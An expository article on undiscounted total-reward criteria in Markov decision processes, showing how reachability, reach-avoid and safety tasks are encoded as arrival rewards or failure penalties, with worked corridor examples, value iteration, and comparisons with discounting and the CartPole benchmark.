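# Total undiscounted reward and the reachability, safety and shortest-path tasks it can express

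## Tasks, policies and sums of reward without discounting

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts step by step in a world where chance plays a part. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. Earlier states and actions do not affect these probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to maximize some summary of these numbers. The simplest summary is the total reward, which is their sum over an unlimited future.

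Besides total reward, two other criteria are common, and *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning* (Puterman and Chan, 2026) gives each of the three its own chapter. Discounting multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so that bounded rewards always have a finite sum. Long-run average reward divides the sum of the first $T$ rewards by $T$ and lets $T$ grow.

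Feinberg explains in the handbook chapter *Total Reward Criteria* that total reward suits problems that nearly always end but whose length isn't fixed in advance, such as search and stopping problems. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2025) point to a newer use in reinforcement learning of large language models, which often has no discount factor and gives a single reward at the end.

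### A corridor with a goal and a pit

Four squares lie in a row: a pit, cell 1, cell 2 and a goal. The agent starts in cell 1. In either cell it can wait, which leaves it where it is, or walk. If it walks, it moves one square toward the goal with probability 2/3 and slips one square toward the pit with probability 1/3. The pit and the goal are absorbing states, which means that the agent never leaves them, and it receives zero reward at every step after it arrives.

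A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, for example cell 1, walk, cell 2, walk, goal, and then the goal forever. A task that ends must therefore be modelled as finishing in an absorbing state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The choice may be random and may depend on the whole history. If it depends only on the current state, the policy is stationary.

Under a fixed stationary policy, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next. Every state in a finite Markov chain is either transient or recurrent. With probability one, the chain visits a transient state only finitely often and returns infinitely often to any recurrent state it has visited. If the agent always walks, cells 1 and 2 are transient. Starting from cell 1, it makes on average 9/7 visits to cell 1 (counting the start) and 6/7 visits to cell 2 before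 it ends in the pit or at the goal, both of which are recurrent. If it always waits, cell 1 is recurrent.

So a state's kind can depend on the policy. Lee and Ryu prove that it is the same under all policies that give every action a positive probability in every state. In the corridor, an agent following any such stationary policy eventually walks, and keeps doing so until it has left both cells for good.

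### Four things to ask of a run

A task here is the set of runs that count as success. We write $s_t$ for the state at time $t$. Four kinds of requirement cover most of the tasks people specify.

- Reachability: the run visits a goal set $G$ at some time. The successful runs are $\{s_t \in G \text{ for some } t\}$.
- Safety, or invariance: the run never visits a failure set $F$. The successful runs are $\{s_t \notin F \text{ for every } t\}$.
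- Recurrence, or a Büchi objective: an event, here a visit to a set $B$, occurs infinitely often. The successful runs are $\{\text{for every } n \text{ there is a } t \ge n \text{ with } s_t \in B\}$.
- Persistence: from some time on the run stays in a set $C$. The successful runs are $\{\text{there is an } n \text{ with } s_t \in C \text{ for every } t \ge n\}$.

These tasks come in complementary pairs. A run is safe exactly when it does not reach $F$, and it fails to persist in $C$ exactly when it visits the states outside $C$ infinitely often. A single visit to the goal is enough to satisfy reachability, and a single visit to the pit is enough to violate safety, but in general no finite beginning of a run determines whether it satisfies recurrence or persistence.

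Each policy gives each of these sets a probability. For the corridor, starting in cell 1, the figures are as follows.

| Policy | Reach the goal | Never enter the pit | Visit cell 2 infinitely often | Eventually stay in cell 2 or the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always walk | 4/7 | 4/7 | 0 | 4/7 |
| Always wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk in cell 1, wait in cell 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The best policy for reaching the goal is poor at avoiding the pit, while an agent that never moves always avoids it. The reward designer has to specify which objective matters.

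### The total and what it has to track

The total reward of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is the limit of its expected partial sums:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0=s\right].$$

Proposed rewards suit a task only if a larger total means a higher probability of doing the task, which is not always the case. Suppose the task in the corridor is to reach the goal, and the designer gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent is in an absorbing state. Always walking takes 15/7 steps on average, so its average total is −15/7. Suppose there is also a third action, jumping straight into the pit. Jumping takes one step, so its total is −1, which is higher than the average for walking even though jumping never reaches the goal.

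Before totals can rank policies at all, though, they have to exist. Three short reward sequences show how they can fail to.

If the rewards are 1, 1, 1, ..., the partial sums are 1, 2, 3, ..., and the total is infinite. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) identifies this unlimited growth as the difficulty with infinite-horizon problems. An infinite total is well defined, but it is useless for comparing policies. Suppose waiting in cell 2 gives a reward of 1 per step and everything else gives 0. The policy in the last row of the table settles in cell 2 with probability 2/3. Another policy tosses a fair coin at the start, waits in cell 1 forever on tails, and follows the first policy on heads, so it settles in cell 2 with probability only 1/3. Both policies have an infinite expected total.

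The rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, ... have partial sums 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which have no limit. To cover every case, authors replace the limit with a lim inf, the lowest level to which the partial sums keep returning (here 0), or a lim sup, the highest such level (here 1). Both always exist if plus and minus infinity are allowed as values. Papers differ on which one they use. Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, take the lim inf of rewards and say that the choice is arbitrary, while Quatmann and Katoen (2020), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*, take the lim sup. Among authors who minimise costs, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, use the lim inf when they do not know that the series converges, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 17* uses the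 lim sup. Because a cost is a negative reward, the lim inf of costs corresponds to the lim sup of rewards, and both are the optimistic choice.

These definitions also differ in when they take the limit. Baier and colleagues, like Quatmann and Katoen, take it along each run and then average over runs, while Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis average first. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the rewards are 1, −1, 1, −1, ... or −1, 1, −1, 1, .... Every expected partial sum is 0, so averaging first gives a limit of 0. Averaging the lim inf of each run gives −1/2, and averaging the lim sup gives 1/2. The order doesn't matter where the sums converge properly, but a reader who moves between papers should check which convention each one uses.

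The last failure occurs when the expected total is a difference of two infinities. For example, a fair coin decides whether every reward is 1 or every reward is −1. The expected partial sums are again 0 at every length, but each run has a total of plus or minus infinity, so the expected total is undefined. Even a slight bias in the coin stops the expected partial sums from staying at 0. If the probability of the positive rewards is 0.51, they grow by 0.02 per step without limit.

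### When the sum exists

The usual safeguard is to add up the positive and negative rewards separately, as $V_+$ and $V_-$, and subtract only at the end. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) treats the total as well defined when at least one of these sums is finite. This condition excludes both the alternating sequence and the coin flip between two infinities, but it allows an infinite total. Lee and Ryu require both sums to be finite for every stationary policy and every starting state.

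Rewards of one sign always pass the weaker test. If all rewards are non-negative, the partial sums never fall, so they either approach a finite limit or grow to infinity. The order of addition also doesn't matter, and the definition of expected reward in the technical report *J-P* (2024) relies on this fact. The same holds for non-positive rewards, except that the partial sums never rise and may fall to minus infinity. Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, traces the study of these two classical cases to Blackwell for non-negative rewards (positive dynamic programming) and Strauch for non-positive rewards (negative dynamic programming). In the corridor, a single reward of 1 for arriving at the goal is non-negative, and its total lies between 0 and 1. A reward of −1 per step is non-positive, and its total is −15/7 for walking and minus infinity for waiting forever.

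Feinberg notes that, with countably many states, stationary policies can come arbitrarily close to the best total from any given starting state when rewards are non-negative, but can fall short of it when rewards are non-positive. Hordijk proved that some stationary policy is optimal if there are finitely many states and actions and the expected sum of the absolute rewards is finite under every policy. For mixed signs, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis obtained comparably strong results for problems of reaching a goal at minimum cost. Their conditions involve proper policies, which are stationary policies that reach the goal with probability one from every state.

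In a finite chain, all three failures can come only from recurrent states. Baier and colleagues point out that each state contributes its reward times its expected number of visits to the total, and for a transient state that number is finite. Lee and Ryu show that if the totals are finite, the expected reward in every recurrent state must be zero. An absorbing state with zero reward meets this condition.

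### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Let the step into the goal pay 1 and every other step 0. To find the best total $v(s)$ from each state, split off the first step. Whatever the agent does, it collects an immediate reward and then faces the same problem from the next state, so

$$v(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \,\right].$$

This is the Bellman equation, with $r(s,a)$ the expected immediate reward and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of moving to $s'$. The pit and the goal have value 0, since nothing more happens there. For the two cells, with waiting as the first option and walking as the second, it becomes

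$$v(1) = \max\{v(1),\ \tfrac{2}{3}v(2)\}, \qquad v(2) = \max\{v(2),\ \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}v(1)\}.$$

If the agent walks in both cells, then $v(1) = \tfrac{2}{3}v(2)$ and $v(2) = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}v(1)$, so $v(1) = 4/7$ and $v(2) = 6/7$. The top row of the table above lists $v(1)$ as the probability of reaching the goal.

Larger problems have too many combinations of actions to try one by one. Value iteration avoids this search by starting with a guess for the values, putting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next guess, and repeating. Starting from zero, it gives these numbers for the corridor.

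| Round | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.815 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 0.543 | 0.848 |
| 6 | 0.565 | 0.848 |
| Limit | 0.571 | 0.857 |

After $k$ rounds, each entry is the most reward the agent can expect within $k$ steps. The remaining error shrinks to 2/9 of its size every two rounds, starting from round 1 for cell 2 and round 2 for cell 1. The entries never decrease because no reward is negative. Feinberg observes that when all rewards have the same sign, value iteration from zero produces a monotone sequence, which therefore converges.

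Starting value iteration from zero matters here. In a discounted problem with bounded rewards, each round brings any two guesses closer together, so every starting point leads to the same answer. According to the MIT lecture, undiscounted problems need not have this property, and the corridor doesn't. If the guess is 1 for both cells, waiting returns 1 in each, while walking returns 2/3 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 2, so the guess doesn't change. Value iteration that starts there keeps giving a success probability of 1 from either cell, although the best the agent can achieve from cell 1 is 4/7.

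## Reaching a goal: one unit of reward on arrival

MAXPROB is the planning task of reaching a goal with the highest possible probability. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, obtain it from any goal-seeking problem by discarding the action costs and maximising only the probability of arrival. The reward is 1 for the step into the absorbing goal and 0 for every other step, as at the end of the corridor example. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, writes the same task as cost minimisation, with a cost of −1 for entering the terminal state and 0 otherwise.

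### From a sum of rewards to a probability

Take a run that starts outside the goal set $G$. Let $T$ be the first time at which the state lies in $G$, with $T=\infty$ if the run never gets there. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \notin G \text{ and } s_{t+1} \in G,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the run never reaches $G$, every reward is 0. Suppose instead that it arrives at time $T$. Every step before step $T-1$ begins and ends outside $G$, so it has reward 0. Step $T-1$ enters $G$ and has reward 1. The agent cannot leave $G$, so every later step begins in $G$ and has reward 0. The total reward is therefore 1 if the agent reaches $G$ and 0 otherwise.

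The expected value of such a zero-or-one variable is the probability of the event. To see that the limit causes no trouble, stop after $n$ steps. The sum so far is 1 exactly when $T \le n$, so its expected value is $P_\pi(T \le n)$. This number never falls as $n$ grows and never exceeds 1, so it converges:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{n\to\infty} P_\pi(T \le n \mid s_0=s) = P_\pi(T<\infty \mid s_0=s).$$

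The total exists and lies between 0 and 1 for any policy, including one that is random, depends on the whole history or waits forever. Kolobov and colleagues give an equivalent definition of the goal probability as the sum over $t$ of the probability that the agent first arrives at step $t$.

If the agent instead receives 1 for every step it spends in the goal, any policy with a positive chance of arriving has an infinite expected total, whether that chance is 99% or one in a million. This mistake is easy to make in models that attach rewards to states. In *J-P*, for instance, the agent collects a state's reward on entering it, and an agent in an absorbing state re-enters that state at every step. Such a model needs an extra absorbing state with reward 0, which the agent enters immediately after collecting the reward of 1 at the goal.

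Per-step penalties do work with the long-run average. Otsubo gives a penalty of 1 for each step outside the terminal state and proves that the average penalty equals the probability of never arriving. A run that arrives receives only finitely many penalties, so its average is 0, while a run that never arrives receives one at every step, so its average is 1.

### One quick attempt or many careful ones

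An agent has two ways to try to reach a goal. "Short" reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and falls into a pit with probability 0.2. "Long" reaches the goal with probability 0.3, falls into the pit with probability 0.05, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, where it can try again. The goal and the pit are absorbing.

Short determines the outcome in one step, so its total is 0.8. If the agent always chooses Long, its total $V$ satisfies $V = 0.3 + 0.65V$, which gives $V = 0.3/0.35 = 6/7$, or about 0.857, so Long is the better choice.

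With a discount factor of 0.9, Short still scores 0.8, because its only reward comes on the first step. For Long the equation becomes $V = 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.65\,V$, so $V = 0.3/0.415$, or about 0.723. The ranking reverses for every discount factor below about 0.962. An agent that maximizes reward discounted at 0.9 therefore chooses Short, which fails in 20% of runs, over Long, which fails in about 14%.

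| Measure | Always Short | Always Long |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 1 step | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| Success within 6 steps | 0.800 | 0.792 |
| Success within 7 steps | 0.800 | 0.815 |
| Success at any time (total reward) | 0.800 | 0.857 |
| Discounted reward, factor 0.9 | 0.800 | 0.723 |
| Average steps until goal or pit | 1 | 2.86 |

A reward of 1 adds the same amount to the total whether the agent arrives on the first step or the millionth, so an agent in the corridor that waits a thousand steps before walking still scores 4/7. Delaying by one step never lowers the total, but waiting forever earns nothing. The Bellman equation can fail to distinguish these two cases, as a later section explains. If there is a deadline, or if each attempt costs money, the arrival reward alone is the wrong specification.

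### The true value is the least non-negative solution

Write $v$ for the value of the starting state in this example and $p$ for the value of the pit. The goal again has value 0. The Bellman equation is

$$v = \max\{0.8 + 0.2p,\; 0.3 + 0.05p + 0.65v\}, \qquad p = p.$$

The pit leads only to itself and gives no reward, so any value $p$ satisfies its equation. Each $p$ between 0 and 1 gives a solution with $v = (6+p)/7$. Setting $p=1$ gives $v=1$, which would mean that the agent always reaches the goal, even from the pit. The correct solution is the smallest non-negative one, $p=0$ and $v=6/7$. The solutions must be restricted to non-negative numbers because $p=-1$ and $v=5/7$ is also a solution, but a probability can't be negative.

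The same holds in any MDP with finitely many states and actions. Let $v_k$ be the result of $k$ rounds of value iteration from zero, and let $V^*$ be the highest achievable probability of arrival.

1. As in the corridor, $v_k$ is the best chance of arriving within $k$ steps, so it never falls and never exceeds $V^*$. Conversely, no policy has a better chance than $v_k$ of arriving within $k$ steps, so no policy has a better chance of ever arriving than the limit of the $v_k$. That limit is therefore $V^*$.
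2. Each round computes $v_{k+1}$ from $v_k$ with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Both sequences converge to $V^*$, so $V^*$ solves the equation.
3. Let $w$ be any non-negative solution. Value iteration starts at zero, which is no larger than $w$. The right-hand side averages values with non-negative weights, so raising a guess never lowers the result. If $v_k \le w$, then $v_{k+1} \le w$ too, and so the limit $V^*$ is no larger than $w$.

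*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also characterises the maximal reachability probability as the smallest solution. *J-P* extends the result to total non-negative rewards in general, allowing countably many states and infinite rewards and values.

In the example, value iteration gives 0.8, 0.82, 0.833, 0.841 and so on, approaching 0.857. The second number is the value of trying Long once and then, if necessary, Short. When the number of steps is fixed, the best plan uses Short only on the last step. Without a deadline there is no last step, so the agent never chooses Short.

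Step 3 of the proof still works if the right-hand side lowers $w$ instead of reproducing it, so any non-negative guess that a round of value iteration does not raise at any state is an upper bound on the true value. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) builds certificates on this principle, so that a small independent program can check the output of a large one. For example, we can check the claim that no policy succeeds with probability above 0.86 by putting $v=0.86$ and $p=0$ into the equation. Short returns 0.8 and Long returns 0.859. Neither is above 0.86, so the claim is correct. Lower bounds take more work, because a solution that is too high also passes the corresponding test for a lower bound. For maximal probabilities, the paper therefore also requires evidence that the goal is a finite distance away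 along suitable actions.

Value iteration from zero doesn't show how far its current values are below the true ones. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran two widely used verification programs, PRISM and Storm, on a small MDP whose correct answer is 0.75. The programs stopped once a round changed the values by less than $10^{-6}$, and both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance. The values in this MDP rise so slowly that many tiny increases remained when the programs stopped.

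One remedy is to run a second iteration that starts at 1 and decreases, stopping when the two sequences nearly meet. On the same MDP, this gave a correct answer after roughly 300,000 rounds. The method relies on the Bellman equation having only one solution, since otherwise the upper sequence can get stuck above the true value. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) proves that, for a Markov chain, fixing the value at 0 in every state that cannot reach the goal ensures there is only one solution. An MDP needs further treatment when the agent can also idle, as in the corridor.

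### Reaching the goal before any failure

Many tasks require reaching a goal without failing on the way. A run satisfies reach-avoid if it visits the goal set $G$ at some time and has not visited the failure set $F$ before then.

Suppose the pit in the corridor had a ladder back to cell 1. An agent that always walks, and climbs out whenever it falls in, would reach the goal with probability one. If a single fall counts as failure, the designer has to remove the ladder from the model, even though it exists in the world. Once the pit is absorbing and gives no reward, a run that falls in can never receive the reward for reaching the goal. The total is then the probability of reaching the goal without a fall, which is 4/7 for an agent that always walks. In general, if $G$ and $F$ don't overlap, the designer makes both absorbing and gives a reward of 1 for entering $G$ from outside both.

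Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, get the same result without changing how the world moves. Let $b(s)$ be 1 in the goal set and 0 elsewhere, and let $c(s)$ be 1 outside both sets and 0 inside either. They add up

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \left(\prod_{i=0}^{k-1} c(s_i)\right) b(s_k).$$

The product is 1 while the run has touched neither set, and 0 after it touches one. If the run reaches the goal first, exactly one term equals 1. If it fails first, or never reaches either set, every term is 0. The only difference from the arrival reward is that a run that starts in the goal scores 1 here.

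Falling into the pit and waiting in cell 1 forever both score 0. The reach-avoid reward doesn't distinguish failing from never finishing, so an agent that can't reach the goal has no incentive to avoid the pit.

### When the task continues after arrival

To compute the probability of reaching a goal, Quatmann and Katoen assume without loss of generality that goal states are absorbing. This doesn't change the probability, because later events cannot undo an arrival. But the absorbing model leaves out what happens after arrival, so it can't express that a robot should return to its charger after a delivery, or that it shouldn't fall into a pit on the way back.

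Simply letting the agent leave the goal again creates a new problem. Suppose an agent at the goal in the corridor can either stay or step back to cell 2, and the designer still pays 1 for every arrival. An agent that starts in cell 1 and stays once it arrives has a total of 4/7. An agent that keeps stepping back and returning also arrives for the first time with probability 4/7, but each further trip succeeds with probability 6/7. Its expected total is

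$$\tfrac{4}{7}\left(1 + \tfrac{6}{7} + \left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^2 + \cdots\right) = 4.$$

This agent earns seven times as much reward as the one that stays put, and it ends up in the pit with probability one. The total now measures the expected number of arrivals.

One bit of memory solves this. Each state $s$ becomes a pair $(s,m)$, where $m$ starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the agent first enters the goal. The reward is 1 when $m$ switches and 0 otherwise. Because $m$ can switch only once, the total reward on each run is again 1 or 0, and both agents score 4/7. The dynamics on the squares don't change, but there are up to twice as many states.

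The bit also lets the designer specify what should happen afterwards. For a delivery followed by a return to cell 1, the designer could instead give a reward of 1 for the first arrival in cell 1 with $m=1$, and end the task there. The agent has to see the bit, since in cell 2 it should head for the goal before the delivery and away from it afterwards. Otsubo similarly adds to each state a label that records whether the task has failed, so that the original costs count only while no failure is recorded.

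### Defining a task without discounting and training with it

Yun and colleagues define the task with the undiscounted total reward and train the agent with a discounted one. Their robots must never leave a set of safe states. They first certify a small base set in which a simple controller can keep the robot indefinitely. A learned backup policy then has a reach-avoid task: it has to bring the robot into the base set from further away without leaving the safe states.

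The undiscounted value defines success. Their analysis assumes deterministic dynamics, so a policy's value from any state is either 0 or 1, and the robot can recover from the states where the best value is 1. For training, they multiply the reward by $\beta^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until arrival and $\beta$ is below 1. Discounting gives the Bellman equation a single bounded solution and favours fast recovery. Speed matters here because the controller checks only whether the backup policy would succeed within a fixed horizon. The undiscounted total is the same for a recovery far beyond that horizon as for one within it.

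When the dynamics are deterministic, a policy that is optimal with discounting succeeds wherever success is possible, because $\beta^N$ is positive for every finite $N$ and so the discounted value is positive exactly when the undiscounted value is 1. Yun and colleagues write that their value function extends naturally to random dynamics. Its definition does, but the best policy with discounting may no longer be the best without it, as the example of Short and Long shows. Yun and colleagues interpret the discounted value as the probability of arriving safely before an independent random clock runs out, which explains the difference. Long's repeated attempts give the clock more time to run out.

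In simulation, a quadrotor could recover from 84% of relevant states with the learned backup policy, compared with 60% with a hand-designed one. The full system stayed safe in all 10,000 test episodes. This safety comes from a separate layer that adjusts every action so that the backup policy can still bring the robot back. When Yun and colleagues removed this layer after training, no episode stayed safe. If the discounted training produced a poor backup policy, the robot could operate only in a smaller region, but the safety guarantee would still hold there, provided that the model of the robot is accurate.

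El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, do not use a sum. They call reachability "fundamentally non-additive" because it depends on whether a trajectory ever touches the target, not on anything that accumulates. Their method gives each state a number that is negative inside the target, discounts these numbers over time and takes the smallest one along the trajectory. Discounting shrinks the numbers without changing their signs, so it doesn't change which states can reach the target. Yun and colleagues object to earlier methods of this kind because what the agent learns depends on the scale and shape of the chosen numbers, which makes training delicate. The arrival reward avoids having to choose these numbers. It can be additive because the absorbing state, or the memory bit, ensures that each run collects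 it only once.

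## Staying safe forever: a penalty for entering a failure state

Avoiding a failure state is the complement of reaching one, so the arrival reward works here with its sign reversed. The designer makes every state in the failure set $F$ absorbing and gives a reward of −1 for the step that enters $F$ from outside. Every other step has reward 0.

The derivation is the same as for the arrival reward. For a run that starts outside $F$, let $T$ now be the time of the first failure, with $T=\infty$ if there is none. The expected reward over the first $n$ steps is $-P_\pi(T \le n)$, and in the limit

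$$V^{\pi}(s) = -P_\pi(T<\infty \mid s_0=s) = P_\pi(\text{safe forever} \mid s_0=s) - 1.$$

If the pit is the failure state in the corridor and the agent starts in cell 1, always walking has a total of −3/7 and always waiting has a total of 0. A penalty of −1000 would rank policies the same way, as long as it is the only reward. The size of the penalty matters once steps also have negative rewards (see the section on dead ends).

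The argument does not require a finite number of states. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) also expresses the probability of reaching a set as a total cost on a modified process, with continuous states such as the energy levels in a power network.

Many failures depend on earlier events as well as the current state. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train an agent on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. An automaton with 31 states can track whether the agent is still keeping this rule. In environments with few enough states to list in a table, they add the automaton's state to the environment's state and label "rule broken" as unsafe. This works for any rule whose violations a finite automaton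 can recognise from a finite beginning of the run. For Seaquest, they instead train a neural network that summarises the history to predict violations, which avoids adding the automaton's state.

### The greatest solution

Let $u(s)$ be the best achievable probability of staying safe forever from $s$, so that the best total is $u(s)-1$. The Bellman equation for the penalty, for a state outside $F$, is

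$$u(s)-1 = \max_a \Big[ -p(F \mid s,a) + \sum_{s' \notin F} p(s' \mid s,a)\,(u(s')-1) \Big].$$

The probabilities of landing inside and outside $F$ add up to 1, so the constants cancel:

$$u(s) = \max_a \sum_{s' \notin F} p(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s'), \qquad u(s)=0 \text{ for } s \in F.$$

No reward is left in this equation. Setting $u=0$ everywhere therefore solves it, and multiplying any solution by a positive constant gives another solution.

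Suppose the agent in the corridor can no longer wait and has to walk. Then $u(1)=\tfrac{2}{3}u(2)$ and $u(2)=\tfrac{2}{3}u(\text{goal})+\tfrac{1}{3}u(1)$, while the equation for the goal is $u(\text{goal})=u(\text{goal})$. If the goal has value $c$, the cells have values $4c/7$ and $6c/7$. The correct choice is $c=1$, because an agent at the goal is safe forever. This choice gives the largest solution in which no value exceeds 1.

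Value iteration finds the maximum safety probability by starting from 1 in every state outside $F$. The value of cell 1 is then 0.667, 0.667, 0.593, 0.593, 0.576 and so on, falling toward 4/7. After $k$ rounds, each value is the highest probability of staying outside $F$ for $k$ steps. If the iteration started from 0, every value would stay at 0. Value iteration on the penalty can start from 0 as usual, because a total reward of 0 corresponds to a safety probability of 1.

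In any finite MDP, the $k$-step survival probabilities never rise with $k$, so they have a limit $\bar u$, and this limit solves the equation. If the agent follows a policy that chooses an action attaining the maximum in each state, the expected value of $\bar u$ after $n$ steps, counting 0 for runs that have failed, still equals $\bar u(s)$. Since $\bar u$ never exceeds 1, the probability of surviving $n$ steps is at least $\bar u(s)$. This holds for every $n$, so the policy stays safe forever with probability at least $\bar u(s)$. Staying safe forever requires surviving every finite number of steps, so no policy can do better, and $\bar u = u$.

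Let $w$ be any solution with no value above 1. Value iteration starts at or above $w$, and each round preserves that order, so $w \le u$. *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) gives the same characterisation for processes with continuous states and no actions.

This proof relies on the agent having finitely many actions. Suppose instead that the agent first chooses a whole number $n$ and then fails after exactly $n$ steps. It can survive any given number of steps by choosing a larger $n$, so every round of value iteration gives 1 for the starting state, even though the agent always fails eventually.

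Stopping value iteration early makes the agent look safer than it is. In the corridor without waiting, two rounds give cell 1 a safety probability of 0.667 instead of 0.571. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2012), in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games*, study this problem in games where two players move at the same time. There, value iteration approaches the safety values from above at an unknown rate, so we can't tell when to stop. It also doesn't produce a strategy that achieves those values.

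A lower bound on $u$ is easy to check, however. A guess is at most $u$ at every state if it is 0 on $F$, never exceeds 1, and does not decrease at any state after a round of value iteration. For instance, if the guess is 0.55 for cell 1, 0.84 for cell 2 and 1 for the goal, one round gives 0.56, 0.85 and 1, so an agent in cell 1 can stay safe with probability at least 0.55.

### Paying for survival instead

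It is more common to give a reward of 1 for every step until failure. The table compares this reward with the failure penalty for four policies. Two of them either fail on the first step or never fail. The other two have a constant hazard, which is the probability of failing on each step if the agent has not already failed.

| Policy | Total survival reward | Total failure penalty | Probability of surviving 100 steps |
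|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at once with probability 0.5, otherwise never | infinite | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fails at once with probability 0.01, otherwise never | infinite | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Hazard of 0.001 per step | 1,000 | −1 | 0.905 |
| Hazard of 0.1 per step | 10 | −1 | 0.00003 |

Under the survival reward, an agent with a 50% risk of failure has the same expected total as one with a 1% risk, because any positive chance of living forever makes that total infinite. If two agents both fail eventually with probability one, the penalty gives them the same expected total, even if one survives 1,000 steps on average and the other only 10.

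With a horizon of 100 steps, all four policies have different values, but the policy with a hazard of 0.001 per step ranks above the one that fails immediately half the time. Over 1,000 steps the order reverses, because the policy with the 0.001 hazard has a 0.368 probability of surviving. The 100-step ranking is right if the task ends after 100 steps. For an agent meant to run indefinitely, someone has to decide how much surviving for a long time is worth compared with a chance of permanent safety.

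The probability of staying safe forever is also sensitive to small errors in the model. Tkachev and Abate take a process that can stay safe forever and add a probability $\delta$ at each step of jumping to a random state that may be unsafe. For any $\delta > 0$, the probability of staying safe forever drops to 0 from every state. A model that omits a one-in-a-billion hazard per step can therefore give a probability of 1 when the true value is 0, even though its predictions for the next thousand steps are nearly perfect.

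Discounting amounts to a random horizon here too. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, define a discounted safety value

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{no failure up to time } t\}\right],$$

which is a rescaled survival reward. They prove that it equals the probability of staying safe until an independent clock stops the run, where the clock has probability $1-\gamma$ of stopping it at each step. Its Bellman equation has a single bounded solution, so the starting guess no longer matters. With $\gamma=0.99$, the hazard of 0.001 scores 0.910 and the policy that fails at once half the time scores 0.505. With $\gamma=0.9999$ they score 0.091 and 0.500.

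Li and colleagues show that the discounted value of any fixed policy approaches its probability of permanent safety as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In a finite MDP, the best discounted value then approaches the best undiscounted one, because only finitely many policies need to be compared. But for any $\gamma$ below 1, a policy's discounted value is at least as high as its probability of permanent safety, and can be much higher.

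### Balancing a pole

In the pole-balancing benchmark, a pole stands on a hinge on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documentation, the agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. By default, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step, including the one on which it fails.

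Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses nearly the same reward and points out that balancing forever would give an infinite return. Gymnasium's current version prevents this by cutting off every episode after 500 steps, so the maximum score is 500. The benchmark's reward threshold is 475.

This threshold doesn't measure what happens after step 500. One agent might drop the pole within a few steps in 5% of episodes and otherwise balance it forever, while another has a 0.0002 chance of dropping it on every step. Their average scores would be just over 475 and about 476. Without the step limit, their expected total rewards under the failure penalty would be −0.05 and −1, because the second agent is certain to drop the pole eventually.

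Gymnasium has an option that replaces the survival reward with −1 for the step on which the agent fails and 0 for every other step. Because the limit of 500 steps still applies, the two agents would score −0.05 and about −0.095, the negatives of their probabilities of failing within 500 steps. Sutton and Barto combine the −1 with discounting. In their version the pole returns to vertical after each failure and the task continues, so without discounting, an agent that keeps dropping the pole would have a total reward of minus infinity. Discounting also reduces the penalty for later failures, which gives an agent that can't avoid failing a reason to delay it.

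### Where an agent can stay safe

The agent in the original corridor can stay safe by standing still, while a pole balancer has to keep moving. End components cover both cases. An end component is a set of states with at least one permitted action in each. No permitted action can take the agent out of the set, and the agent can get from any state in it to any other using permitted actions. Cell 1 with the action of waiting is an end component. If a patrol robot must change rooms at every step, two rooms joined by a reliable door form an end component together, but neither room does alone. An end component is safe if it contains no failure state.

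In a finite MDP, the best probability of staying safe forever equals the best probability of reaching a safe end component without failing first. The former is at least as large as the latter because, once the agent is in a safe end component, it can avoid failure forever by taking only the component's permitted actions.

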